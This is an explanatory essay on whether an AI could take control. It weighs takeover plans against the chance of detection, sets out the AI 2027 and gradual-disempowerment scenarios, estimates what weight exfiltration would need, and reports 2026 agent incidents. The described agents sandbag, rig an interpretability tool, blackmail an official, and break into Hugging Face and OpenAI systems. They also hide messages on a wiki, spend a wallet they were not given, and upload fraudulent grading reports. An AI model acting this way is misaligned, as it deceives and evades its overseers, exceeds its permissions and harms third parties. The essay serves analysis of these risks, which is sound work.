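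Critics also argue that the plan is unlikely to work because the probabilities of its steps multiply. Sable's plan needs at least six things to go right, from getting past its safeguards to getting the world to rely on its treatments. If each of six steps had a 70% chance of success, the whole plan would succeed about 12% of the time (0.7⁶). With a 99% chance at each step, it would succeed about 94% of the time. The result depends almost entirely on how reliable each step is, and a critic can make any project look unlikely to succeed by dividing it into enough steps.

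A planner can also retry a failed step, unless the failure exposes the plan. For example, a plan might have five steps, and each attempt at a step might have an even chance of working. The AI can repeat a step as often as it likes, but each failure has a probability *d* of exposing the plan, and people then stop it. The chance of completing one step is 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5*d*), and the chance of completing the plan is that number to the fifth power.

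| Chance that a failed attempt exposes the plan | Chance of completing all five steps |
|---|---|
| 1% | 95% |
| 10% | 62% |
| 50% | 13% |
| 100% | 3% |

The inputs are invented, but they show that detection can matter more than the difficulty of the steps. In the incidents of 2026, OpenAI's monitor caught one agent within minutes, but Anthropic missed an intrusion for months. Attempts to break into computers take little effort, and many fail without anybody noticing. People would very likely notice a failed attempt to seize a power station, and the AI behind it would probably not get a second chance.

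### The limits of foresight

Lee thinks Yudkowsky and Soares have themselves explained why even a very clever planner is limited in how far it can avoid failures by foreseeing them. They argue that engineers grow AI models instead of designing them, and so cannot tell what goals a model will end up with. They compare this to evolution, which might produce nothing like a peacock's tail if it ran again from a similar start, and say "you can't predict the specifics no matter how clever you are". Yet they also guess that a superintelligence would need less than a week to work out the secrets of DNA and could then design new forms of life to order. Lee asks why an AI should find living things so easy to predict if the results of evolution and training are not.

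The two claims do not flatly contradict each other, since it is possible to control something without being able to predict its whole history. Plant breeders, for example, had great success before anyone knew what a gene was. But Lee is right that some things cannot be predicted, however clever the predictor is, and chaos theory explains why.

In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that the error in a forecast doubles every day and that the forecast stops being useful when it is wrong by 3.2 degrees. If the thermometers are wrong by 0.1 degrees, the forecast reaches that point after five days. To gain ten more days, a forecaster would need an initial error 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times smaller, which means thermometers accurate to about a ten-thousandth of a degree everywhere that affects the forecast. Another ten days would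 require the same improvement again, so instruments about a million times more accurate would extend the forecast only from 5 days to 25.

An intelligent forecaster makes better use of the measurements, but no amount of intelligence can recover decimal places that nobody measured.

Some parts of a takeover would be hard to predict, much like the weather. Battles, financial panics and political scandals involve many people reacting to one another, and a small accident early on can change the outcome. The comparison is loose, because nobody has measured how quickly forecasting errors double in a war or an election. Lee suspects that such systems are too complex for anyone to understand or control perfectly, although he expects AI to help with both. Defenders can also make themselves unpredictable. If inspectors drew lots to decide which data centre to visit, an AI could not predict their choice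 by studying their characters.

Other parts would be much more predictable. The same program given the same input normally produces the same output, so an AI could rehearse an operation against a copy of the software. A backup generator stops when its fuel runs out. Crowds are often easier to predict than individuals. If one person in a hundred would accept odd jobs from an anonymous employer, and each decided independently, an AI that approached 10,000 people could expect about 100 acceptances, and rarely fewer than 80 or more than 120, even though it could not know in advance which people would accept.

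If an AI approached 10,000 people and only one in a thousand would report the approach to the police, the chance that none of them did would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. Someone will almost certainly report an AI that tries to build a large conspiracy, though the police may not take the report seriously.

A planner can also react to events instead of predicting them. A reader commenting on Lee's review at Understanding AI quotes the writer Gwern, who points out that fast control, good prediction and powerful intervention can substitute for one another. The plasma in a fusion reactor is extremely chaotic and would dissipate in milliseconds if left alone, but control systems that are not particularly clever hold it in place with very rapid corrections. In the weather example, someone who could measure the temperature every morning and nudge it back into line would never need to forecast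 more than a day ahead.

This is the best answer to the argument from chaos, and it suits an AI well, since an AI could watch many things at once and respond faster than any person. But engineers have already surrounded the plasma with sensors to measure it and magnets to control it. An AI that wanted to steer a country would first need some comparable means of control, and getting it would be much of the work of a takeover. People, unlike plasma, can also resist being steered, and Lee expects them to have advice from other AI systems nearly as capable as the rogue one. Each correction would also be another action that somebody might notice.

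The limits on foresight therefore matter most for a plan that has to work the first time, such as a simultaneous attack on every government. They hinder an AI much less if it gathers money and access over several years and can drop whatever is not working.

### Knowledge that requires experiments

Chaos is only one reason thinking cannot always replace trying things out. Lee argues that clever people design better experiments, but the results still regularly surprise them, so progress often depends on how fast they can gain real-world experience.

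Sometimes intelligence is not enough because a fact is missing. The laws of physics do not determine which impurities a given block of silicon contains or where they are, so somebody has to examine it. An AI that had read every physics paper would know no more about the impurities than anyone else until it had the measurement.

In other cases the AI would have all the facts it needed but could not finish the calculation. Physicists know the equation that governs the electrons in ordinary materials, but they generally cannot solve it exactly. On a coarse grid with ten points along each of the three dimensions of space, each electron has 1,000 possible positions. A plain table of the quantum state of 28 electrons, the number in one sodium atom and one chlorine atom together, would then have 10⁸⁴ entries, more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

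Physicists get round this by using approximations, but these can still take a long time. With one common method, the time required grows with the cube of the number of electrons. If 100 electrons take a minute, 1,000 take about 17 hours and 10,000 take nearly two years. With a more accurate method, the time grows with the fourth power, so if 100 electrons take 100 minutes, 10,000 take about 19,000 years. A superintelligence might well find better approximations, and nobody knows how much better they could be. But to learn whether it could trust a new approximation on an unfamiliar material, it would eventually have to get someone to make the material and measure it.

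People who expect rapid progress reply that an AI would need far fewer experiments than human scientists do, because it could learn from existing data, simulate most candidates and test the rest in parallel. In 2020, for example, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods that could take months or years for a single protein. But it had learned from well over 100,000 structures that experimenters had worked out over the previous five decades. An AI may be able to skip a great deal of laboratory work where such a record exists, but there is none for a kind of machine that nobody has built.

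Parallel testing saves time but requires many more tests. Suppose an AI needs to find the right setting for an industrial process among a million possibilities, and each test takes a month and shows only whether the setting was too high or too low. With one test at a time, each result halves the range, and the search takes 20 months. With nine tests at once, each round cuts the range to a tenth, and the search takes six months and 54 tests. With 999 at once, it takes two months and 1,998 tests. A large company could pay for the fastest option, but a rogue AI would have to weigh the 18 months saved against the attention a thousand simultaneous experiments would attract.

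Dividing up the work also does not shorten every delay. A thousand laboratories cannot find out in a week what a drug does to people after five years.

Suppose a project now takes ten years, with six spent on design, analysis and meetings and four on construction and testing. If AI reduced the thinking time to zero, the project would still take four years. If simulation then removed three-quarters of the physical work, it would take one year. That would be ten times faster than now, but still much slower than the weeks or days in the fastest takeover scenarios. To finish the project in ten days, an AI would have to eliminate more than 99% of the physical work as well as all the thinking.

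The split between thinking and physical work in this example is made up, and past big projects may make the physical part look longer than it has to be. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from initial design to large-scale production, but many of the delays in a programme like that come from budgets, politics and safety rules, which an AI that ignored governments would not respect. Past projects are therefore a poor guide to the minimum time needed.

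The reply is most convincing for software, where an AI can run trials without help and with almost no resources, and least convincing for new manufacturing methods and anything that depends on how bodies or societies change over years. A rogue AI could avoid part of the problem by reading the results of experiments that people do for their own reasons. This would be safe and take few resources, but the AI would learn only at the speed of human science, and everyone else could read the same results.

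### How long people would remain necessary

In his 2023 article, Lee observed that the world had far fewer industrial robots than workers, that most robots could do only one job in one factory, and that few if any could repair a power line or replace a failing server. But he did not think an AI would need people forever. Within a few decades, he wrote, robots might do a large share of physical work, and an AI takeover might then become more plausible. He expected this to happen gradually enough for people to change course if they disliked where it was heading.

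Because of that concession, he wants people to be cautious about self-driving cars, humanoid robots and military drones, and to consider rogue AI each time they decide whether to automate another part of the economy. He also says the computers that run power plants and pipelines should not be directly connected to the internet. For safety-critical systems, he repeats an expert's advice to use physically separate networks and keep human workers in control on site.

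Lee has since debated Ajeya Cotra, whose forecast supplied some of Karnofsky's inputs, in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty, with a median of fifty years and a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens. He bases this largely on his years of reporting on self-driving cars and sidewalk robots, which have always taken longer than people expected because physical projects need a lot of capital and run into practical obstacles that software does not.

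That experience is relevant, but most of it comes from a period when people did nearly all the engineering. He and Cotra disagree partly about whether AI engineers would hit the same delays.

Even people who expect explosive growth agree with Lee about the order of events. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* predicts that physical production will take off after AI research does, and more slowly at first. This is partly because robots take longer to make more robots than AI takes to make better AI, and partly because robot technology improves more slowly. Its efficiency doubles perhaps every one to four years. At a steady pace, a thousandfold improvement would take ten doublings, or 10 to 40 years. In the explosion Forethought describes, it would probably take less time.

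In the first of Forethought's three stages, AI systems make human workers much more productive by telling them what to do, which requires no new robots. Fully autonomous robot factories come second, and nanotechnology comes third.

That first stage is a problem for physicalism because people would still turn the valves and replace the servers, as Lee wants, but on an AI's instructions. Truman could overrule his physicists because he understood well enough what the bomb was for. If a power company's managers can no longer tell a good instruction from a bad one, their physical control of the plant will not protect them much.

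## The view that the outcome depends on what people hand over first

The managers of that power company have come to depend on instructions they cannot check, without breaking any law or losing any fight. Some writers think this kind of dependence is the most likely way for an AI to gain control of the world. Governments are strongest against an enemy they have recognised, so open defiance would be the hardest route for an AI. It would do better to obey, or seem to obey, until it no longer needed to, or to work through officials who believed they were in charge. On this view, an AI that was harmless in a country with its own clerks, engineers and officers might be impossible to stop in a country that had not kept them.

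### How authority becomes too expensive to use

Suppose a government lets an AI system schedule the freight in its ports. The system is faster and makes fewer mistakes than the people it replaces, so the decision is a good one, and a port that refused would lose ships to its neighbours. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how this competition pushes people to delegate even when they are uneasy about it. Governments might hand over tax collection, hospital supplies and army logistics for similar reasons.

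People then lose the skills, because nobody pays to train schedulers for work that a machine already does, and the last people who remember how to do it retire. Meanwhile the port has grown to handle twice the traffic, on timetables that no human office could produce, so even a fully trained staff would have to turn ships away if it took over.

The system could use people instead of robots to carry out its decisions. When police officers check a driver's papers today and the computer shows a warrant, they arrest the driver, usually without knowing who issued the warrant or why. An AI that could add entries to the warrant database could send loyal officers to arrest anyone it chose. At present this would soon fail, because the prisoner would come before a judge and somebody would look for the paperwork. It would work for longer if the same system also kept the court's records and drafted the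 prosecutor's case.

Legal authority can survive as people hand over control. A British monarch may still refuse assent to a bill, but none has done so since 1708, and one who tried it now would cause a constitutional crisis and lose. A minister with the legal power to switch off the AI system that supplies the cities with food would be in a similar position.

The more people depend on an AI, the surer officials must be that it is working against its owners before they switch it off. As a rough calculation, let *C* be the harm caused by switching the system off and *H* the harm it would do if it were working against its owners. Switching it off is worthwhile when the probability that it is working against them exceeds *C* ÷ *H*. If *H* is 100 and *C* is 1, officials should switch it off when that probability exceeds 1%. If dependence has raised *C* to 40, the probability must exceed 40%,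 and if *C* is above 100, they would leave the system running even if they were certain. An AI that writes the reports officials read can also keep their suspicions low.

These numbers are invented, and *H* would rise too, since a system in charge of more can do more damage. But ministers would immediately face the consequences of switching it off, whereas the harm from leaving it on would be uncertain and perhaps years away, so most of them would probably give more weight to *C*.

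### The "race" ending of *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) tell a detailed story of an AI that gains power in this way. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In a note added in November 2025, they explain that 2027 was the single year they had thought most likely for human-level AI to arrive, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

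In the story, an American company called OpenBrain relies on an AI called Agent-4 for its research. Training has taught Agent-4 to succeed at tasks and to look honest. It doesn't try to escape from its data centre, because it has more to gain by staying. As long as OpenBrain trusts Agent-4, the company will let it design the next model, Agent-5, which Agent-4 intends to make loyal to itself.

Agent-4 gets caught anyway. Agent-3, an earlier model that helps monitor it, finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some safety research, as though they had been holding back. Probes of Agent-4's internal workings also suggest that it thinks about deception and takeover when it has no reason to. OpenBrain's safety researchers circulate a warning inside the company. By then Agent-4 runs much of the company's daily business, including its computer security. A committee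 of company and government representatives votes six to four to keep using it, because a Chinese rival is only two months behind.

Sable succeeds by staying hidden. Agent-4 survives being found out, because the people in charge think they cannot afford to stop.

Agent-5 then works to win the committee's trust. It suppresses any evidence that would alarm them and builds a rigged tool for reading AIs' thoughts, which is accurate in every test but falsely reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless. Within months it is advising most senior officials. It could plausibly attempt a coup by then, but people might still "pull the plug". So it mostly follows the rules and commits a crime, such as blackmailing an official, only when it is extremely sure of getting away with it. O'Keefe and colleagues expect an AI henchman to behave the same way, except that Agent-5 has no human boss.

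In 2028 Agent-5 convinces the US military that China is building new weapons, and the Chinese AI makes the same argument about the US in Beijing. Generals reluctantly agree to take people out of military decisions. Both governments waive regulations in special zones where the AIs direct the construction of robot factories. The next year the two AIs propose a peace agreement under which they will jointly design a successor to replace them both, but the successor serves the AIs that designed it. Governments keep giving it permission to expand until the middle of 2030, when it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

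In the story, people last have a plausible chance of controlling their future in December 2027, about two and a half years before the attack. In between, the economy booms and most diseases become curable. The AI captures the state first, and defies it only once the state can no longer enforce its orders.

The plot depends on how close the race is. If the rival had been two years behind instead of two months, the committee would have had little reason to take the risk. The plot also depends on one American company being far ahead of the others. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026) revisits that assumption in light of the industry at the start of that year. A government with several similar suppliers could replace a suspect system with another supplier's, which would make *C* much smaller if the replacement was trustworthy.

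### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues leave out the schemer altogether. In their account no AI has to seize power, or even want it.

On this view, people control governments and companies in two ways. Some controls are explicit, such as voting and choosing what to buy. Others exist only because institutions need people. A government that depends on its citizens to pay taxes, staff its offices and fight its wars has to keep enough of them willing to do so. If AI systems did the work and earned most of the taxable income, citizens could still vote, but the government would need their cooperation much less.

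The armed forces are the clearest case. A ruler who orders soldiers to fire on a crowd has to consider that they might refuse, and automated security forces largely remove that risk. Any one state would find it hard to hold back from automating, because a country that kept people in every decision might be slower than its rivals. Eventually sovereignty could become nominal, with a parliament still passing laws but its members unable to work out for themselves what those laws were for or what they would do.

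In this account, the state's offices and ceremonies remain, but people lose the influence they once had over AI systems, which keep operating. This happens without AI defying the state or capturing it.

Oil-producing countries provide some evidence. Governments that rely on oil revenue need less from their taxpayers, and many of them are undemocratic. Norway is often cited as an exception, because it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil. That suggests a country would do better to settle how it controls its AI systems before it depends on their income.

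*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises two scenarios of this kind, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, and points out that such accounts assume AI will keep improving without interruption while people steadily lose influence. There is reason to doubt that both would happen together, because AI development depends on investors, power stations and chip factories. People who were losing their jobs and their say in politics could disrupt all of these with strikes, hostile laws or riots, but only while the economy still needed them.

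### Coups by people who control AI

People might also use obedient AI systems to take over a state. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) note that a coup has always needed many helpers. The August 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev, for example, collapsed within three days, partly because soldiers and commandos would not storm the Russian parliament building. A leader who could use AI systems to operate drones and do the work of officials would need far fewer people to cooperate.

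The study describes several ways people could use AI to seize power. A head of government could insist that military AI systems obey him instead of the constitution. A company's leaders could build secret loyalties into a model that the army and the civil service later adopt, and it would work normally until the coup. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them for planning, hacking and weapons design. In these cases, the AI would break the law on people's orders to help them capture the state, with no plan to take power itself.

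Making AI obedient could therefore make this danger worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) describe this as a dilemma in *Misalignment or misuse?*. An AI that does not share its makers' goals might take over for itself, while one that obeys gives enormous power to whoever instructs it. They argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, and that good governance and controls on AI systems are also needed.

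In the alternative ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes to slow down, and some of the people in charge consider a coup. They hold back partly because they fear that their allies, or the AIs, would betray them. The new models also reason in plain English, which makes a secret loyalty much harder to hide. The committee then gives every member access to the logs of all conversations with the models, so that nobody can get an AI's help in plotting against the rest.

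People who used AI to stage a coup might lose control to the AI. One reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* points out that the plotters would have to trust AI systems to seize power for them, and could not easily use people to keep those systems in check during the coup. If the systems had aims of their own, the plotters would have removed every soldier and official who might have stopped the systems.

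### Why governments would arm the most powerful systems

Governments might give an AI weapons without being tricked into it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that states will want AI that serves their own interests, so the most powerful systems will probably come from states trying to extend their influence. A state that puts other things ahead of power is likely to lose ground to states that don't. If so, the systems that mattered most would be built by ambitious governments to outcompete other countries, even if most governments were cautious.

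Fear, like ambition, would push states to automate. Automated weapons leave less time for decisions in a crisis, which gives the other side a reason to automate too. Planes and missiles are fairly easy to count, but nobody can reliably measure a rival's AI, so each side may suspect that it is falling behind. Several governments have given assurances that people will stay in charge of nuclear weapons, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep to this. They cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating the decision to launch, and suggest that doing so might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground.

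Rivalry between states could also protect an AI that had broken with its own government. In *AI 2027*, US officials worry less about what a rogue AI could do alone than about it finding protection with a foreign adversary. They are thinking of Hernán Cortés, who escaped from the Aztec capital and came back to destroy it with an army made up mostly of the Aztecs' local enemies. Rendall and colleagues quote a similar suggestion that an AI might send its code to governments with little to lose, along with a promise of world domination. An AI with such a patron would have police to guard its data centre and a state to pay its electricity bill, but it would then be ignoring every government except that one.

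Generals have good reasons to resist handing over control, because they care a great deal about whether they can control their weapons, and an AI of doubtful loyalty is a poor weapon. An all-out race is also not certain, since Rendall and colleagues do not think China yet appears bent on racing to superintelligence. Kokotajlo and Larsen, who worked on *AI 2027*, called in July 2026 for an agreement between the major powers to avoid such a race. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), they want to spread development that might otherwise take a single year over many years, perhaps a decade.

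### Whether defiance is the wrong thing to study

If dependence decides the outcome, studying an AI that ignores governments may seem a mistake, because an AI could gain power while obeying them. Agent-5 obeys most laws while it is gaining power. The systems that Kulveit and colleagues describe might obey all of them, and an AI helping with a coup does exactly what its owner asks. An inspector who checked only whether each system followed instructions could have passed all three. A more useful inspection would ask how long the country could manage without the system, and who would notice if it had to do so.

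The defiant case still matters, because an AI that has schemed its way to power must eventually stop obeying, and it will then need electricity, hardware and repairs like any other rogue AI. How much of this it already controls depends on what people have handed over. An AI that broke away in 2026 would have controlled very little. Defiance is also easier to notice than dependence. The break-ins of 2026 led to a Senate hearing, but a scheduling system that works gives legislators no reason to hold one.

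Those who think intelligence is enough reply that a sufficiently capable AI would not need people to hand over anything first. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider the objection that, for an AI, the drawbacks of disempowering humanity would outweigh the benefits. They answer that the benefits would be very high for most goals, and that the task should be easy for an AI far superior to people, which would keep the drawbacks small. Rendall and colleagues think a superintelligence could persuade people to leave it switched on, so the only chance to stop it would come before it reached that level. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that gradual disempowerment is a major part of the problem, but warns that things could go wrong earlier and faster, especially if the first attempt to align a superintelligence fails.

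This reply depends heavily on the words "far superior". Agent-5 is already better at AI research than any human genius, yet in the story it waits, because people still have nuclear weapons and a lead in physical capabilities. It can wait because it loses almost nothing from a delay of a few years.

Other AIs might act sooner. *AI 2027* concedes that an AI might try to escape early if it could not be sure of making its successor loyal. A model that expected its developer to replace it within six months, with a successor it could not influence, would gain nothing by waiting for people to trust it with a power grid, so it might act while it was still weak and likely to fail. Replacing models often could therefore lead to more attempts at defiance, at a stage when governments had a better chance of defeating them.

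Those who stress machines, people and time reply that societies can take back what they have delegated. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, delegation is not permanent disempowerment if people keep the effective right to decide, have an alternative to the system, and have institutions that can revise the arrangement. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* depicts such a reversal. OpenBrain cuts the link through which Agent-4's copies share their thoughts, questions the copies separately and catches them in contradictory lies. It then shuts Agent-4 down and returns to the older Agent-3. The company loses its lead over China as a result, and the US government compensates by merging rival companies' computing power into OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%.

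Countries have given up dependencies nearly as deep. Russia's share of the European Union's pipeline gas imports fell from more than 40% in 2021 to about 8% in 2023. Prices rose sharply, but other countries had gas to sell, and Europe's homes stayed heated. Europeans accepted the higher prices because Russia had invaded Ukraine and left little doubt about the danger of relying on it. An AI that kept behaving well would give countries no such reason to stop relying on it.

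A government could partly make up for the missing warning by running its ports or its tax office without AI for a week each year, much as hospitals test their backup generators. It would learn how much disruption withdrawing AI would cause while that disruption was still manageable.

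## Whether it could keep running on computers outside its developer's control

An AI that escaped its developer's control before any country depended on it would still need a computer to run on. Its chances of keeping one depend largely on how big the model is and how soon the computer's owner notices it.

An agent can control servers on another continent while its model runs entirely in its developer's data centre, on the specialised AI chips called accelerators. If the developer stops the model, the agent stops too, although ordinary programs it has left on other machines may keep running. To keep running outside the developer's control, the agent would have to get a copy of its weights onto other hardware and start the copy there.

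### How much hardware a leading model needs

Developers rarely publish the sizes of their best models, but the hardware needed to run a model of any given size can be estimated. Suppose a model has one trillion weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and each takes up one byte. The weights then fill about 1,000 gigabytes, all of which must be in the accelerators' own fast memory for the model to run at a useful speed. If each accelerator has 192 gigabytes, the model needs at least six of them (1,000 ÷ 192 ≈ 5.2). In practice it needs somewhat more, because every task in progress also takes up memory. A standard AI server holds eight accelerators.

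Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each word they produce. This saves a lot of calculation but no memory, since the next word may use different ones.

The weights also have to be copied over a network. Sending a thousand gigabytes takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second, the speed of a good home connection, and 13 minutes over a 10-gigabit link of the kind data centres use. If the developer limited traffic out of the machines that hold the weights to one megabit per second, it would take three months. File size is therefore a serious obstacle only where somebody has limited the outgoing traffic.

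| Model | Size of the weights | Least hardware that holds them | Time to send at 100 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion parameters, half a byte each | 15 GB | One good gaming card | 20 minutes |
| 1 trillion parameters, half a byte each | 500 GB | 3 accelerators | 11 hours |
| 1 trillion parameters, one byte each | 1,000 GB | 6 accelerators | 22 hours |
| 10 trillion parameters, one byte each | 10,000 GB | 53 accelerators | 9 days |

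Home computers would be a poor place to run a model of this size. A good gaming card has perhaps 32 gigabytes of memory, so the trillion-parameter model would have to be divided among 32 computers, and every word fragment would pass through all of them in turn. If each step over the internet took 30 milliseconds, the model would produce about one fragment a second. Chan and colleagues put a top researcher's daily work at about 500,000 fragments, which the model would take nearly six days to produce at that speed. It could work on several tasks at once, but it would stop whenever somebody turned off one of the 32 computers, unless another held the same piece of the model.

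A rented server suits the AI much better. The whole model fits on one machine, and the company that owns the machine may mistake the AI for an ordinary customer running an AI model. The AI would have to pay the rent or get somebody else to pay it. A large data centre could hold many more copies, but it also has staff who watch how the machines are used.

Smaller models loosen these limits. Storing each parameter in half a byte halves the hardware needed, usually with a small loss of quality. A model with 30 billion parameters fits on a single gaming card. It is much less capable than the leading models of its day, but Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware and progress, estimated in August 2025 that the best performance available anywhere reached consumer hardware within about a year.

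But a large rogue model could not shrink itself to fit, so it would have to train a smaller model or use an existing one. The smaller model would be less capable and might not pursue the same aims. Sable faces a similar problem when it delays making itself more intelligent because that might change its goals.

### Who owns the machines

A few countries and companies own most of the suitable hardware. In a 2025 survey of large AI computing clusters, Epoch AI found that about 75% of the computing power was in the United States and about 15% was in China. Companies owned roughly 80% of the computing power surveyed, and governments and universities owned most of the rest. The survey covered perhaps 10% to 20% of the world's total, and the shares may have changed since.

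John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, thinks this scarcity makes an escape unrealistic for now. *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, an Associated Press article (Ortutay, 2026), quotes him as saying that today's smartest models "require massive data centers just to run them" and that very little infrastructure could host one.

He is right about most of the world's computers, but a single copy does not need a massive data centre. Developers need data centres that large to train new models and serve hundreds of millions of customers. One copy of the trillion-parameter model would fit on one server, and a model ten times larger would need seven servers. Nvidia alone has sold millions of AI accelerators. If ten million suitable accelerators are in use, a copy running on six would use less than a millionth of them.

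One server could also do a lot of work. If it produced 2,000 word fragments a second across all its tasks, it would produce about 173 million a day, the output of roughly 350 researchers by Chan and colleagues' figure. That workforce would be the size of a large hacking group or a medium-sized company, far smaller than an army. Thickstun's objection gets stronger as the AI's ambitions grow, because a million workers would require thousands of servers, and the owners would be much more likely to notice the loss of that many.

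Concentrated ownership helps only if the owners know what their machines are doing. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of new technologies, told Ortutay that an AI might arrange to run on an outside company's hardware. Its developer could then no longer turn it off, and whoever was paying for the hardware might not know the AI was there.

### The breach of Hugging Face

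The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 came closer to running on computers outside their developer's control than any earlier system whose behaviour is public. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the events back to May, when agents in training began leaving notes for one another in a shared store of software packages. OpenAI had meant them to work alone and, in many cases, without the internet, but they also found a way to get online through the store.

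In early July OpenAI ran a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must use a software flaw to retrieve a hidden code. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of them impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks began to help one another cheat. They soon worked out how to produce the hidden codes, but believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the test never made that check, so the attack gained them nothing.

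The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took some private data. From 13 July they turned back to OpenAI's own network, where they gained full administrator access to a research cluster. An alert on 19 July led the company to investigate and start ending the test runs, eleven days after the agents had set up their main message board. OpenAI had missed earlier chances to intervene. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, and on-call staff traced it to the message board but decided the test could continue.

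This is strong evidence that agents can take control of other organisations' computers over several days without anyone directing them, but much weaker evidence that they could run on those computers. OpenAI's account mentions no theft of model weights, and the models kept running on hardware that OpenAI could switch off. Escaping also wouldn't have helped the agents with their aim, which was to pass a test at OpenAI.

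The last week of the incident matters most here because a developer can lose control of computers in its own building. Agents that administered a cluster running the models might start extra copies of themselves or hide the ones already running. The cluster they reached supported the virtual computers on which agents carry out commands, and OpenAI does not describe it as running the models themselves. Outsiders have not checked this part of OpenAI's account. Greenblatt (2026) explains in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agreement with OpenAI limited the investigation to the agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face attack and excluded the later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure.

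Some of the agents also got in one another's way, and a few refused to take part or tried to stop the transfer of private data. If a group of agents tried to smuggle out its weights, a single dissenting member could end the attempt by raising the alarm.

### The wiki and the 19 published cases

In May and June, before the breach, OpenAI agents had used a German programmers' wiki as another message board. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found about 17,000 posts on the site, which had received around 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents exchanged answers to test questions and advice on getting round restrictions. Nolan's *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026) reports that when the wiki's moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent directed the others to a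 backup page. The posts stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI viewed the site, and the researchers inferred that the company had shut the agents down.

The wiki shows that notes useful to an AI can survive outside its developer's control. They stayed online after individual agents had finished, and later agents could use them to continue the work. But a wiki stores text and cannot run a model. The moderators struggled to remove the agents' pages, whereas OpenAI seems to have ended the activity at once.

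By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that most of them happened in May or June and that the company did not discover or disclose them until months later. In one case from 26 June, which OpenAI discovered in September, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. The model questioned whether it had permission to use the money, reasoned that the funds were "effectively abandoned", and used them for a payment its task required.

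That payment was for a test task, and making one purchase with somebody else's money is much easier than paying a year's rent on a server. The delay is more worrying, because if a developer can take nearly three months to notice a payment by a model on its own computers, a hosting company might take at least as long to notice a stranger's model on a computer it rents out.

In the most recent of the 19 cases, on 6 October, a model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings. OpenAI had announced stricter controls about six weeks earlier. Developers now rely on AI to read logs that are too long for people to read, so an untrustworthy grader might also fail to report other agents' misconduct.

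The 19 cases are only those that OpenAI both discovered and chose to publish, so the count is not a rate and gives little indication of how many million runs went as intended. None of the cases Forlini describes involves a model moving its weights to outside hardware.

### Assigned tasks and lax security

Some experts think "rogue" is the wrong word for these incidents. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Ortutay that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" in test environments with extremely lax security. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, called the Hugging Face breach negligence rather than the work of a super-capable AI.

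Much of what OpenAI has published supports them. The company had reduced the models' safeguards for the test and was not running the monitors that read agents' reasoning. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. When it later repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround its public ChatGPT models, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold.

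A hundredfold reduction is less comforting when companies run agents in very large numbers. If the safeguards cut the rate of attacks from one run in a hundred to one in 10,000, a million runs would still produce about a hundred attacks. OpenAI says it had tested and validated the isolated environment, and that the agents got out by combining previously unknown flaws. Better monitoring would probably have caught the agents sooner, but it is harder to blame the company for every flaw they found.

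Misra's point about training gives reason for concern as well as reassurance. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, also thinks training had probably rewarded the agents for cheating, because a scoring program that doesn't detect a cheat "pays out anyway". OpenAI didn't mean to teach the agents to attack other companies. If training can produce that behavior by accident, it could also produce a model that looks for hardware of its own, for instance because its tasks go better when nobody can interrupt them.

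The objection does show how far the incidents fall short of an escape. A model that is only trying to complete a test has no reason to keep running after the test ends. The agents of 2026 were able to get into other people's computers, but no one has reported that they planned to stay there.

### Amodei's warning about the internet

Amodei used the breach as the starting point for his warning in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September 2026. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, quotes the passage. Amodei feared a takeover of the internet within 6 to 12 months, between March and September 2027. It would rely on "a persistent botnet", a lasting network of hijacked computers under common control, and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

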